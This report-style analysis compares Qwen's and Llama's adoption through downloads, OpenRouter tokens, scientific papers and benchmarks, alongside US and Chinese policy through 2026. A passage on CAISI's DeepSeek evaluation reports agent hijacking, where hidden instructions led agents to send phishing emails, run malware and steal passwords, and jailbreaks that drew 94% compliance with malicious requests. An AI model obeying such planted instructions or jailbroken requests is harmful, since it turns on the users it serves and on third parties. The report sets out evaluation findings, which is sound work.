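OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through a single interface and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. It records how many tokens go in and out. Token counts are a much closer measure of actual use than downloads, and they don't depend on Hugging Face.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly token figures for the ten most used open-weight models. Meta's share of those tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share peaked at 75.6% in June 2025 and was still 31.1% in January 2026.

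Meta's "zero" means only that no Llama model was in the top ten that month. The top-ten cutoff may also leave out some use of Qwen, because Alibaba's traffic is spread over many models, any of which could rank below tenth.

Full totals solve this problem. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, add up all tokens for each developer's open-weight models between November 2024 and November 2025:

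| Developer | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.59 |
| Meta (Llama) | 3.96 |
| Mistral | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | 1.65 |

Llama was third, so people were still using it. Qwen had 1.4 times as many tokens as Llama, but DeepSeek had 2.6 times as many as Qwen.

The likely reason is model size. People pay a service like OpenRouter to run models that won't fit on their own computers, but Qwen3-4B runs on a decent laptop. Aubakirova and colleagues find that models under 15B were losing share of open-weight tokens to larger ones, but about 75% of downloads in the ATOM data are of models under 10B. The two sources mostly capture different users, and the OpenRouter ranking is consistent with DeepSeek's lead among the largest models on Hugging Face.

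Qwen's successes on OpenRouter were also among its larger models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from November 2024, more or less created the market there for models between 15B and 70B. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B did well among models above 70B.

#### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's users are unusual. About 52% of the tokens for open-weight models went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters. For Chinese models, about 33% went to roleplay and 39% to programming and technology. The data also excludes use by, for example, a bank that runs Llama on its own servers or rents it from Amazon.

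Counting tokens also gives some users more weight than others. The average request had grown to more than 6,000 input tokens by late 2025, while programming requests often had over 20,000. One programmer can therefore count as much as several people asking short questions.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call the platform "a representative lens" on how people use language models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* considered OpenRouter but decided against using it, because its users and choice of models are limited and it favours models that people can't easily rent elsewhere. These objections are more convincing, at least for comparing companies' total use.

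The rankings also change quickly. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the top-ten tokens by January, but it had no comparable share of downloads. Tunguz, an investor, says the lead among open-weight models passed to MiniMax and Kimi around that time, then shifted again as Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek released new models. Qwen's lead over Llama on OpenRouter is therefore more informative as a total for the year than in any single month.

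The choice of total also affects each country's share. In Lambert and Brand's top-ten data, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. Aubakirova and colleagues include closed models and average the weekly shares over a year, which gives Chinese open-weight models 13.0% of tokens and those from elsewhere 13.7%. This averaging gives weeks of light use in late 2024 as much weight as weeks of heavy use a year later, which makes the Chinese share look smaller.

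### Scientific papers

Papers provide a different sort of evidence, because researchers usually name the models they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles in four steps:

1. A program looked for the names of language models.
2. For ambiguous names, a classifier removed false matches, such as "solar" in a paper about solar energy.
3. A second classifier separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Its accuracy was 89%.
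4. A third removed statements about using AI to help write the paper.

This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. About 40% used a single model family and the rest used two or more. A researcher comparing many models may include Llama only because readers expect it, so the single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers choose when they need one model.

| Family | Single-family papers, 2026 | Papers with several families, 2026 |
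|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI's closed models) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

Llama's share had peaked in 2025 among papers that used only one model family, at 12.0%, and in 2024 among papers that used more than one, at 58.7%. Because research takes months to publish, many of the 2026 papers must reflect choices researchers made in 2025, around the time Qwen passed Llama in downloads.

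Qwen's lead varies around the world. Dunivin compared single-family papers by the institutions of their first and last authors, adjusting for date and field. In 2026, papers with an author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model. Papers with no visible link to China had a 9.2% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model and an 18.5% chance of using a non-Chinese one.

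Outside China, researchers who chose one open-weight family still seem to have favoured non-Chinese ones by two to one. The 18.5% for non-Chinese families also includes Gemma, Mistral, gpt-oss and others, so Llama wasn't necessarily ahead of Qwen there.

The data on institutions also have large gaps. Dunivin could find an author's country for 77.1% of single-family papers overall, but for only 39.5% of those that used Qwen in 2026. The country analysis therefore omits most recent Qwen papers, and its percentages for Chinese models are probably too low. The 22.0% and 8.6% in the table don't depend on knowing the country.

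Scientific use also favours Qwen. Small Qwen models had become the usual starting point for reinforcement learning research, and university labs have more reason than companies to choose a model they can retrain cheaply.

### Do automated tests and small models explain Qwen's lead?

Automated tests are the main reason to doubt Qwen's download total, because they tend to download small models. When Longpre's team removed repeat downloads, Qwen fell behind DeepSeek and China's lead over the United States nearly disappeared.

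Lambert and Brand accept that such traffic inflates the totals, and think the effect may be stronger for models with unusual architectures. They reply that "all available usage data is strongly correlated" with downloads and shows the same trends and a similar distribution. They don't give a figure for the correlation.

Other measures of use mostly support Qwen's lead over Llama. Qwen is ahead in derivative models, OpenRouter traffic and scientific papers, none of which can come from tests that only load a model. OpenRouter is the most useful check because it favours large models, where Qwen is weakest. Qwen's lead on OpenRouter is smaller, at 1.4 to 1, but it doesn't depend on tiny models.

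Small models are also downloaded by many different users. With repeat downloads removed, the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters. Many of the downloaded models are embedding models, which tend to be small, so this is weaker evidence about Qwen in particular.

Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek in ATOM downloads, derivatives and papers but far behind it on OpenRouter, which contradicts the claim of a "similar distribution". Its lead over Llama also varies, from 1.4 to 1 in OpenRouter tokens to 2.6 to 1 in single-family papers and over 6 to 1 in new derivatives. These figures cover different periods, but they vary too much to treat any one as the size of Qwen's lead.

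The other measures can't confirm that Qwen passed Llama in late summer 2025, because Qwen was ahead in derivatives months earlier and the paper counts are yearly. The download margin was only 0.5% at the end of August, so test traffic could easily have changed the date, but it can't explain Qwen's lead on measures that tests don't affect.

| Measure | Period | Qwen | Llama | Leader | Main blind spot |
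|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM downloads (Lambert and Brand) | Total to 28 February 2026 | 942.1M | 476.0M | Qwen | Counts repeats and automated tests |
| One download per user per day (*Economies of Open Intelligence*) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 4.6% | At most 2.2% per Meta account | DeepSeek, among model developers | Misses Llama 3.1 and credits copies to their uploaders |
| AI World downloads (Praas and colleagues) | 2025 | Over 750M (Qwen2.5) | Over 500M (3.1 and 3.2) | Qwen | Counts repeats, and only a model's first year |
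| CAISI downloads (reported by MEXC) | Total to September 2025 | Alibaba third | Meta second | OpenAI | Includes much older models |
| New derivatives (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 69% | 11% | Qwen | Open to spam, and ignores how much people use each derivative |
| OpenRouter tokens (Aubakirova and colleagues) | November 2024 to November 2025 | 5.59 trillion | 3.96 trillion | DeepSeek, among open-weight developers | Misses models that people run themselves or rent elsewhere |
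| Single-family papers (Dunivin) | January to June 2026 | 22.0% | 8.6% | GPT overall, Qwen among open-weight families | Covers only research, with a publication delay |

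## What the change meant for US and Chinese leadership in 2025

By late 2025, China had the most used and the best open-weight models, while the United States had the best models overall, including closed ones. Two claims about American leadership can therefore both be right. The campaign behind the ATOM data had been saying that "America has lost its lead in open models", and about a month after Qwen passed Llama, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates".

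### The best open-weight model

In July 2024, Llama 3 still outperformed every open-weight model from China, according to The ATOM Project. When the project went public on 4 August 2025, Chinese developers had made the top ten open-weight models on LMArena's leaderboard and the top three on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that month, but they did not win back the lead for the US.

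Meinhardt and colleagues list the 25 highest-rated open-weight models on Chatbot Arena as of 4 December 2025. Twenty-two models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the top US model, gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba had eight of these, DeepSeek seven, Moonshot AI and Z.ai three each, and the delivery company Meituan one. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Developer | Arena rating | Artificial Analysis index |
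|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 1442 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1438 | 66 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | 1429 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | Alibaba | 1427 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 1426 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Alibaba | 1416 | 62 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Alibaba | 1382 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 1368 | 59 |

The figure of 22 makes the gap look wider than it was, because it counts versions of the same model separately. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, appears both with and without reasoning. The ratings are also fairly close. GLM-4.6's 74-point lead over gpt-oss-120b means voters would prefer it about 60% of the time.

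The US model, gpt-oss-120b, does better on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines ten tests. Only three of the 22 Chinese models beat it: Kimi K2 Thinking and two reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B. Arena voters preferred Qwen3-30B-A3B to gpt-oss-120b, though the Qwen model is a quarter of the size and scored 15 points lower on the index. Both rankings had a Chinese model in first place, but Qwen, the most downloaded family, was close to the top rather than first.

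### The best model of any kind

Closed models from Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI had slightly higher Arena ratings than any Chinese model on that December date. The differences were so small that the site listed these models as tied for first place with Anthropic's best model and models from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba's tied model was presumably closed, since its best open-weight model was in the second rank.

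Tests of practical work showed a clearer US lead. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (US, closed) | Claude Opus 4 (US, closed) | gpt-oss (US, open) | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
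| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Kimi K2 Thinking trailed both closed US models in software engineering and hacking, even though these were no longer the newest US models. It did much better in science and mathematics, and on another mathematics test it beat GPT-5 by 93.1 to 91.8. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly conclude that Chinese models are catching up, based on two composite measures, the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks.

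The best open-weight model of late 2025 was Chinese, but a weaker US model, gpt-oss, spread much faster. A month after its release, the Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had less than a twentieth as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had at the same stage, and a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

### Arguments about which kind of leadership matters

The ATOM Project's case is mainly about research. Google published the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and researchers everywhere built on it. The campaign argues that progress still depends on many people being able to inspect and modify models. Closed laboratories employ many of the best scientists, but they concentrate on their next product and can explore only a fraction of the ideas. If the best open-weight models are Chinese, researchers will build on those, and China will gain the influence that the United States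 once had. The campaign's main example is reinforcement learning research, which relied heavily on Qwen.

The campaign proposed several well-equipped US laboratories. It argued that spreading the same money over many small projects would not produce a leading model, and that relying on a single laboratory would be too risky. Each laboratory would need perhaps 50 to a few hundred people. Together they should produce very large models, with roughly 100 to 600 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones, including some that can run on a phone. The campaign wanted results within 6 to 12 months.

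Supporters included Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face; Percy Liang of Stanford; and Oleksii Kuchaiev, a research director at Nvidia. Some had a commercial interest, since Hugging Face hosts open models and Nvidia sells chips used to run them.

This argument's weak point is that US researchers can use Qwen as freely as Chinese researchers can. The campaign replies that they need models they fully understand, including how they were made. The dispute over whether Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on its test questions supports this reply, because outsiders couldn't inspect Alibaba's training data. But Meta did not publish Llama's training data either, and a fully documented European model would meet the need just as well as an American one. The research argument therefore supports publishing data and code more than it supports American models. In favour of American models, the campaign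 also cites fears of hidden backdoors and censorship, and compares cheap Chinese models to subsidised exports that undercut US firms.

The campaign also changed its diagnosis. In August, it described Meta as competing alone against five Chinese laboratories. In November, it listed about 20 US laboratories as releasing good open models, roughly as many as in China, and attributed their lesser impact to smaller models and stricter licences.

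Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, was more concerned about whether the United States was doing enough to stay at the frontier. "I worry less about, 'Are we adopting open source models from China?'" he said in May 2026, as quoted by Lung in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*. Alphabet sells closed models and also gives some away, so this position suits its business, but there is evidence for it. US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips, which is one reason they favour mixture-of-experts designs. Revenue is another weakness. Meinhardt and colleagues find that Chinese developers, like Western ones, still earn money from open models only indirectly, and think it is unclear how lucrative this will be. Z.ai, which made the top open-weight model on the December Arena list, had revenue of $105 million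 in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Chinese commentators reply that most customers don't need the best model. In Global Times' *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen*, Bi Qi, chief scientist at China Telecom, contrasts US companies' pursuit of "ultimate performance" with cheaper Chinese models that suit ordinary commercial use. Global Times is a state newspaper, but some US companies behave as Bi describes. The two sides disagree about how much valuable work needs a frontier model. CAISI's scores support Pichai's view for hard programming tasks, but an older or smaller model may be enough to answer routine customer questions.

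Meinhardt and colleagues are more concerned with who depends on whom than with who is winning. (One of them, Christopher Manning, also signed the ATOM Project's appeal.) A company that can run a good-enough Chinese model itself no longer has to rent a US one. But it may become dependent on a Chinese cloud service if it gets the model through one. Huawei, for example, markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa. The important question is who controls the hardware and software around the model, which Hugging Face downloads don't show.

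The brief therefore recommends collecting data on real deployments before making policy, and keeping up selective contact with Chinese laboratories on safety. It also warns that China's lead in open-weight adoption was only a year old and might not last.

### The Chinese government's case for open source

China has officially supported open source since at least its 2017 national AI plan. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) identifies three aims in Chinese policy documents: to get more developers and companies building on shared technology, to set common standards, and to rely less on foreign suppliers. A 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy calls for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". It also encourages academic institutions to consider open-source work alongside publications when they assess researchers.

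Abroad, the Chinese government presents open models as a matter of fairness. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 promotes open-source AI and shared development across borders, in implicit contrast to US export controls and closed models. President Xi Jinping repeated the call for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. This position is in tension with China's domestic content rules, which affect how developers train their models.

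Meinhardt and colleagues report that the Chinese government has mostly helped open-weight developers by training engineers and supporting research and computing infrastructure, and has seldom subsidised them directly. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state help before its V3 model attracted attention. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after that.

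Alibaba has its own commercial reason to give Qwen away, because it is China's largest cloud provider and companies that adopt Qwen may rent its servers. The government could also change its mind, particularly after a serious accident or security threat. Official attention also has drawbacks for companies, as some DeepSeek executives reportedly face travel restrictions.

### US responses in 2025

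The three main US responses were to DeepSeek-R1, which President Trump called "a wake-up call", rather than to Qwen's download total. Two of them came before Qwen passed Llama.

The first was the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. It gives three reasons for supporting open-weight models: start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and scientists need access to the weights. It adds that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) calls this support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

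The measures were modest. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the government would:

- help create markets in which start-ups and academics can buy computing power without long contracts
- give researchers more access to companies' computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot programme
- publish a new research and development plan
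- bring companies together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

The plan lets developers decide whether to release their weights, and its open-model section does not commission or fund a US open model. The ATOM Project welcomed the change of tone but argued that programmes like NAIRR could not produce leading models because they did not concentrate enough resources in one place.

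OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 almost six years earlier. Their Apache 2.0 licence let US companies use a strong domestic model without Llama's conditions. Meinhardt and colleagues think competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open models, though some of the shift had already begun.

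The third response was CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September under instructions in the Action Plan. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks. Only one of the US models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, so this was largely a test of open Chinese models against closed American ones. In software engineering and hacking, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) highlights CAISI's finding that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance.

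The security results were worse for DeepSeek, even though they are for R1-0528, its most secure model:

- **Agent hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads while doing a task for its user. Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to obey. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
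- **Jailbreaking.** A user words a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

NIST gives the "12 times" figure for hijacking, but Meinhardt and colleagues apply it to jailbreaking. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

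### Which of these findings apply to Qwen

CAISI did not test any Qwen model in that evaluation, so its figures for cost, hijacking and jailbreaking may not apply to Qwen. It also isn't safe to assume that all Chinese models behave alike, since none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested it in 2026.

The finding on performance probably does apply to the Qwen models available when Kimi K2 Thinking came out. By CAISI's measures, Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it was still behind the leading US models.

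Some direct evidence on censorship comes from CAISI, which included Qwen3-Next-80B when it tested how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI named R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which implies that Qwen3-Next-80B was less censored. This result covers only one Qwen model and may not hold for the small ones that account for most downloads.

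Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Qwen or gpt-oss on their own hardware can remove its safeguards, so a good jailbreaking score offers limited protection against deliberate misuse. Users of Alibaba's apps and online services put their data under Alibaba's control, and it may end up in China. Running Qwen on a private server or with a trusted cloud company largely avoids that risk. Meinhardt and colleagues know of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

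### AI Singapore adds Qwen

In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of SEA-LION, its family of language models for Southeast Asia, based on Qwen. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the release as a switch from Llama to Qwen, as did Global Times, which relied on a statement from Alibaba.

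AI Singapore had already built a version of SEA-LION v4 on Google's Gemma 3 27B before it added one built on Qwen. Its *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025) is dated 25 August, three months before the Qwen release. The previous generation had also used a Gemma model. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page lists models in the newest generation built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss model, but none built on Llama. In Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, who runs partnerships for the programme, calls this a "multi-architectural strategy".

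Language was the main reason given for choosing Qwen. Qwen3-32B covers 119 languages, while earlier open models, including Llama, performed poorly in Indonesian, Thai and Malay, according to Alibaba's statement. AI Singapore supplied regional data, and the model was trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) adds that the resulting model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages.

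Gemma had many of the same advantages. It supports over 100 languages, and the SEA-LION version also runs on a 32-gigabyte laptop. That version came fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM and first for Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Both companies helped with the training. Meta had no new model of about 30B parameters, which may have mattered as much as Llama's weakness in Thai. Singapore's large Chinese-speaking population, which analysts in Global Times credited, is an unconvincing explanation because SEA-LION is meant for languages such as Burmese, Malay and Vietnamese.

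The choice was a symbolic success for Alibaba but had almost no effect on downloads. In 2026 the Qwen and Gemma versions of SEA-LION's main text model each had about 1,300 recent downloads on Hugging Face, which credited them all to AI Singapore.

### Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service

In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company's customer service agent used 13 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. "We're relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," he said in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* (Lung, 2025), calling it "very good" and "fast and cheap". Airbnb used OpenAI's latest models much less in its live service because others were faster and cheaper.

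The agent reduced the number of users who needed human help by 15%, and Airbnb said average resolution time fell from nearly three hours to six seconds. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much Qwen contributed.

In April 2026 two US House committees wrote to Airbnb about security and customer data, citing that interview. Chesky answered that Airbnb was not an Alibaba customer and that an open model gives its developer no access to data. His point about data is right if Airbnb runs the model itself or through a non-Chinese provider, but it doesn't settle whether Qwen is easy to hijack. He also now stressed that Airbnb used a variety of open models, including American ones.

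Airbnb shows why the three kinds of leadership can diverge. It had access to OpenAI's best models but often chose cheaper ones. Even if Airbnb used Qwen heavily, this might barely add to Alibaba's download total.

### Did US restrictions push China towards open models?

Jin and colleagues suggest that US attempts to hold back Chinese AI made open models more attractive in China. If developers can't count on foreign chips and services, models they can run and modify themselves become more valuable.

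To test this, the researchers studied GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted weekly forks, which are personal copies of someone else's project, around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which supports the US chip industry, and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

For each group of projects, the change in forks was calculated by subtracting the average number in the week before an event from the average in each later week. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group, compared with 0.012 in the US group. The Chinese increase equals one extra fork a week for every seven projects.

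A further comparison subtracts the China–US difference for projects unrelated to language models, which should remove any general increase in Chinese programmers' activity. This makes the design better than a chart of two rising lines, but it has serious problems.

The largest weakness is how the researchers identified the country. They assigned forks made from hour 0 through hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States, which gives China 18 hours of the day and the United States six. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's normally are, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the morning on the US East Coast. If forks were spread evenly around the clock, a worldwide increase would look three times as large in China as in the United States. The measured increase was twelve times as large, so the uneven split may not explain all of it, but nobody can tell how many of the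 programmers in the "Chinese" group were in China.

Other events also fell within the study's five-week windows. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 24 days after that month's export controls, and a famous Chinese model could easily have increased forks by itself. Comparing the forks with those of unrelated projects doesn't remove this effect, because the release would mainly affect language-model projects. The week before the October 2022 controls included China's National Day holiday, which probably lowered the starting point for the Chinese group.

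Jin and colleagues report that the gap was widest around the export controls, as their explanation would predict. They rightly describe the restrictions only as "associated" with the change, since the study's design doesn't support a causal claim. The study also measures copying of code, so it can't show why Alibaba released Qwen's weights or why people outside China downloaded them.

The timing suggests that the restrictions at most strengthened an existing trend. Both governments supported open-source AI before the 2022 controls, and many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, so Meta's releases also helped create the competition. A more convincing study would use programmers' stated locations and repeat the calculation for weeks without a policy event. If forks rose just as much in those weeks, the restrictions would not explain the increase.

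The same paper found that US patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at US companies write about the Chinese models in their papers. Jin and colleagues think that companies avoid naming Chinese models in patents for legal and political reasons, and that patents therefore understate the models' commercial use. Delay may be another reason. The United States normally publishes patent applications 18 months after filing, so much of the work that companies did with Qwen in 2025 would not yet be visible.

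## 2026: the gap grows and both companies change

Qwen models had 87.5 million downloads on Hugging Face in December 2025, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen's eight largest rivals (Llama, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had 61.3 million combined. By February 2026, Qwen's monthly downloads had risen 76% to 153.6 million, while the rivals' combined total had risen 16% to 71.2 million.

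Lambert and Brand warn that the release of Qwen3.5 may have exaggerated February's gap. But the four Qwen3.5 models with published early figures had a combined 11.1 million downloads in their first 30 days, so even a full month of downloads would account for only a sixth of the 66 million that Qwen had gained since December. The other Qwen3.5 models would have needed about five times as many downloads as these four to account for the rest. Most of the increase must therefore have come from older Qwen models, whether people or automated programs were downloading them.

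### Why the 2026 figures don't form one series

Several larger numbers followed, and news reports often set them side by side as if they showed steady growth.

| Qwen downloads | Period | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5 million | December 2025 | Tracked language models on Hugging Face | Lambert and Brand |
| 700 million | Total to early January 2026 | Hugging Face, according to the Qwen team | Xinhua |
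| Over 1 billion | Total to 22 January 2026 | Not stated | KrASIA |
| 153.6 million | February 2026 | Tracked language models on Hugging Face | Lambert and Brand |
| 2.045 billion | January to July 2026 | Nearly all Qwen repositories on Hugging Face | eWeek |
| Over 3 billion | Disputed | All platforms, according to Alibaba | China Daily, eWeek |

The 700 million downloads that Xinhua reported on 13 January closely match the ATOM data. Subtracting February's downloads and a typical month's downloads for January from the total at the end of February leaves about 695 million at the start of the year. The Qwen team also compared itself with the same eight developers as Lambert and Brand, so it may have been quoting their data.

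Nine days later, KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* put the total at over one billion, citing Hugging Face as the source. Qwen was then gaining roughly 100 million downloads a month, so it can't have gained 300 million in nine days. The second figure must cover more models, more websites or both.

The largest independent count is in Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), published on 14 August. According to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), the report lists 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen in the first seven months of the year, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen had nine times as many downloads as Meta.

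Qwen's figure averages 292 million downloads a month, nearly twice the ATOM figure for February. Some of the difference comes from which models each figure counts. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that including every Qwen repository raises the total only slightly, to 2.061 billion, so the main figure presumably includes the embedding models that Lambert and Brand exclude. Meta's 227 million also covers the whole company, not just Llama.

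Some of the increase is real growth in recorded downloads, though one model accounts for a suspicious amount of it. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images, must have had fewer than 40 million downloads in late March, since it was not among the leaders of its size class. On 23 May it had 206.8 million, more than any other model on Lambert and Brand's lists. It had gained at least 167 million in about two months, more than the entire Qwen family gained in February. The count can't show whether a large deployment or a test system produced these downloads.

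Hugging Face's other findings show that a large download count can mean little. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the same seven months, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That is three quarters of the total for all Qwen models. No model published in 2026 was among the site's 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, had also begun requesting files directly from the site, adding a source of automated traffic that barely existed when Qwen passed Llama.

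Counts of derivative models are also inconsistent. Hugging Face found 151,448 models built on Qwen in August 2026, fewer than the 180,000 that the Qwen team had reported in January. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that people added 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, there would have been about 110,000 at the start of the year, slightly fewer than the 113,000 that Hugging Face had reported for mid-2025. The definition must have changed, or someone removed a lot of models. The comparison within the August count is at least consistent, and Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama.

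### Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads

A day after Hugging Face published its report, Alibaba announced in an emailed statement that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai wrote in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) that the models had reached this number "in the past six months". But China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) and eWeek both gave it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including Alibaba's ModelScope.

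Alibaba's number is more likely a lifetime total. Adding the roughly 700 million downloads from before 2026 to Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion by the end of July, and two more weeks at the same rate would bring that to nearly 2.9 billion. This is close to Alibaba's number, though the check is rough because the two counts differ in scope. If Alibaba's number covered only six months, ModelScope and other sites would have had to supply roughly another billion downloads in that time, which is possible but not supported by any published count. However, a lifetime total would leave little room for downloads from ModelScope.

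In *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, Zhang (2026) attributed the figure of 3 billion downloads in six months to Hugging Face, which had counted 2.045 billion over a longer period. The Next Web correctly attributed the 3 billion to Alibaba and treated the gap between the two figures as a sign that Alibaba was overstating its lead. It called Alibaba's figure "about a third larger" than Hugging Face's, but it is 47% larger. If Alibaba was giving a lifetime total for every platform, the two figures measure different things and needn't conflict.

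None of this affects Qwen's rank, but Alibaba's figure of 3 billion isn't comparable to Meta's 227 million, because Meta's covers seven months on one website.

### From Qwen3.5 to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 in a wide range of sizes. The most downloaded early model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 12.7 million downloads in its first 60 days, twice as many as the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, which had 6.3 million. The largest, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, had 4.2 million. The 35B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it answers quickly on a machine with enough memory to hold it.

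Junyang Lin, who had led the Qwen team's technical work, left in March. Qwen's downloads kept rising, but most were of models Alibaba had trained before he left, so they are a poor measure of how his departure affected the team. The team's later releases are better evidence, and they came at a steady pace.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
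| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February | 397B | 17B | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 2,400B | 95B | Open |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August | 27B | 27B | Open (Apache 2.0) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 26 August | 125B | 6B | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 2,400B | 71B | Closed |

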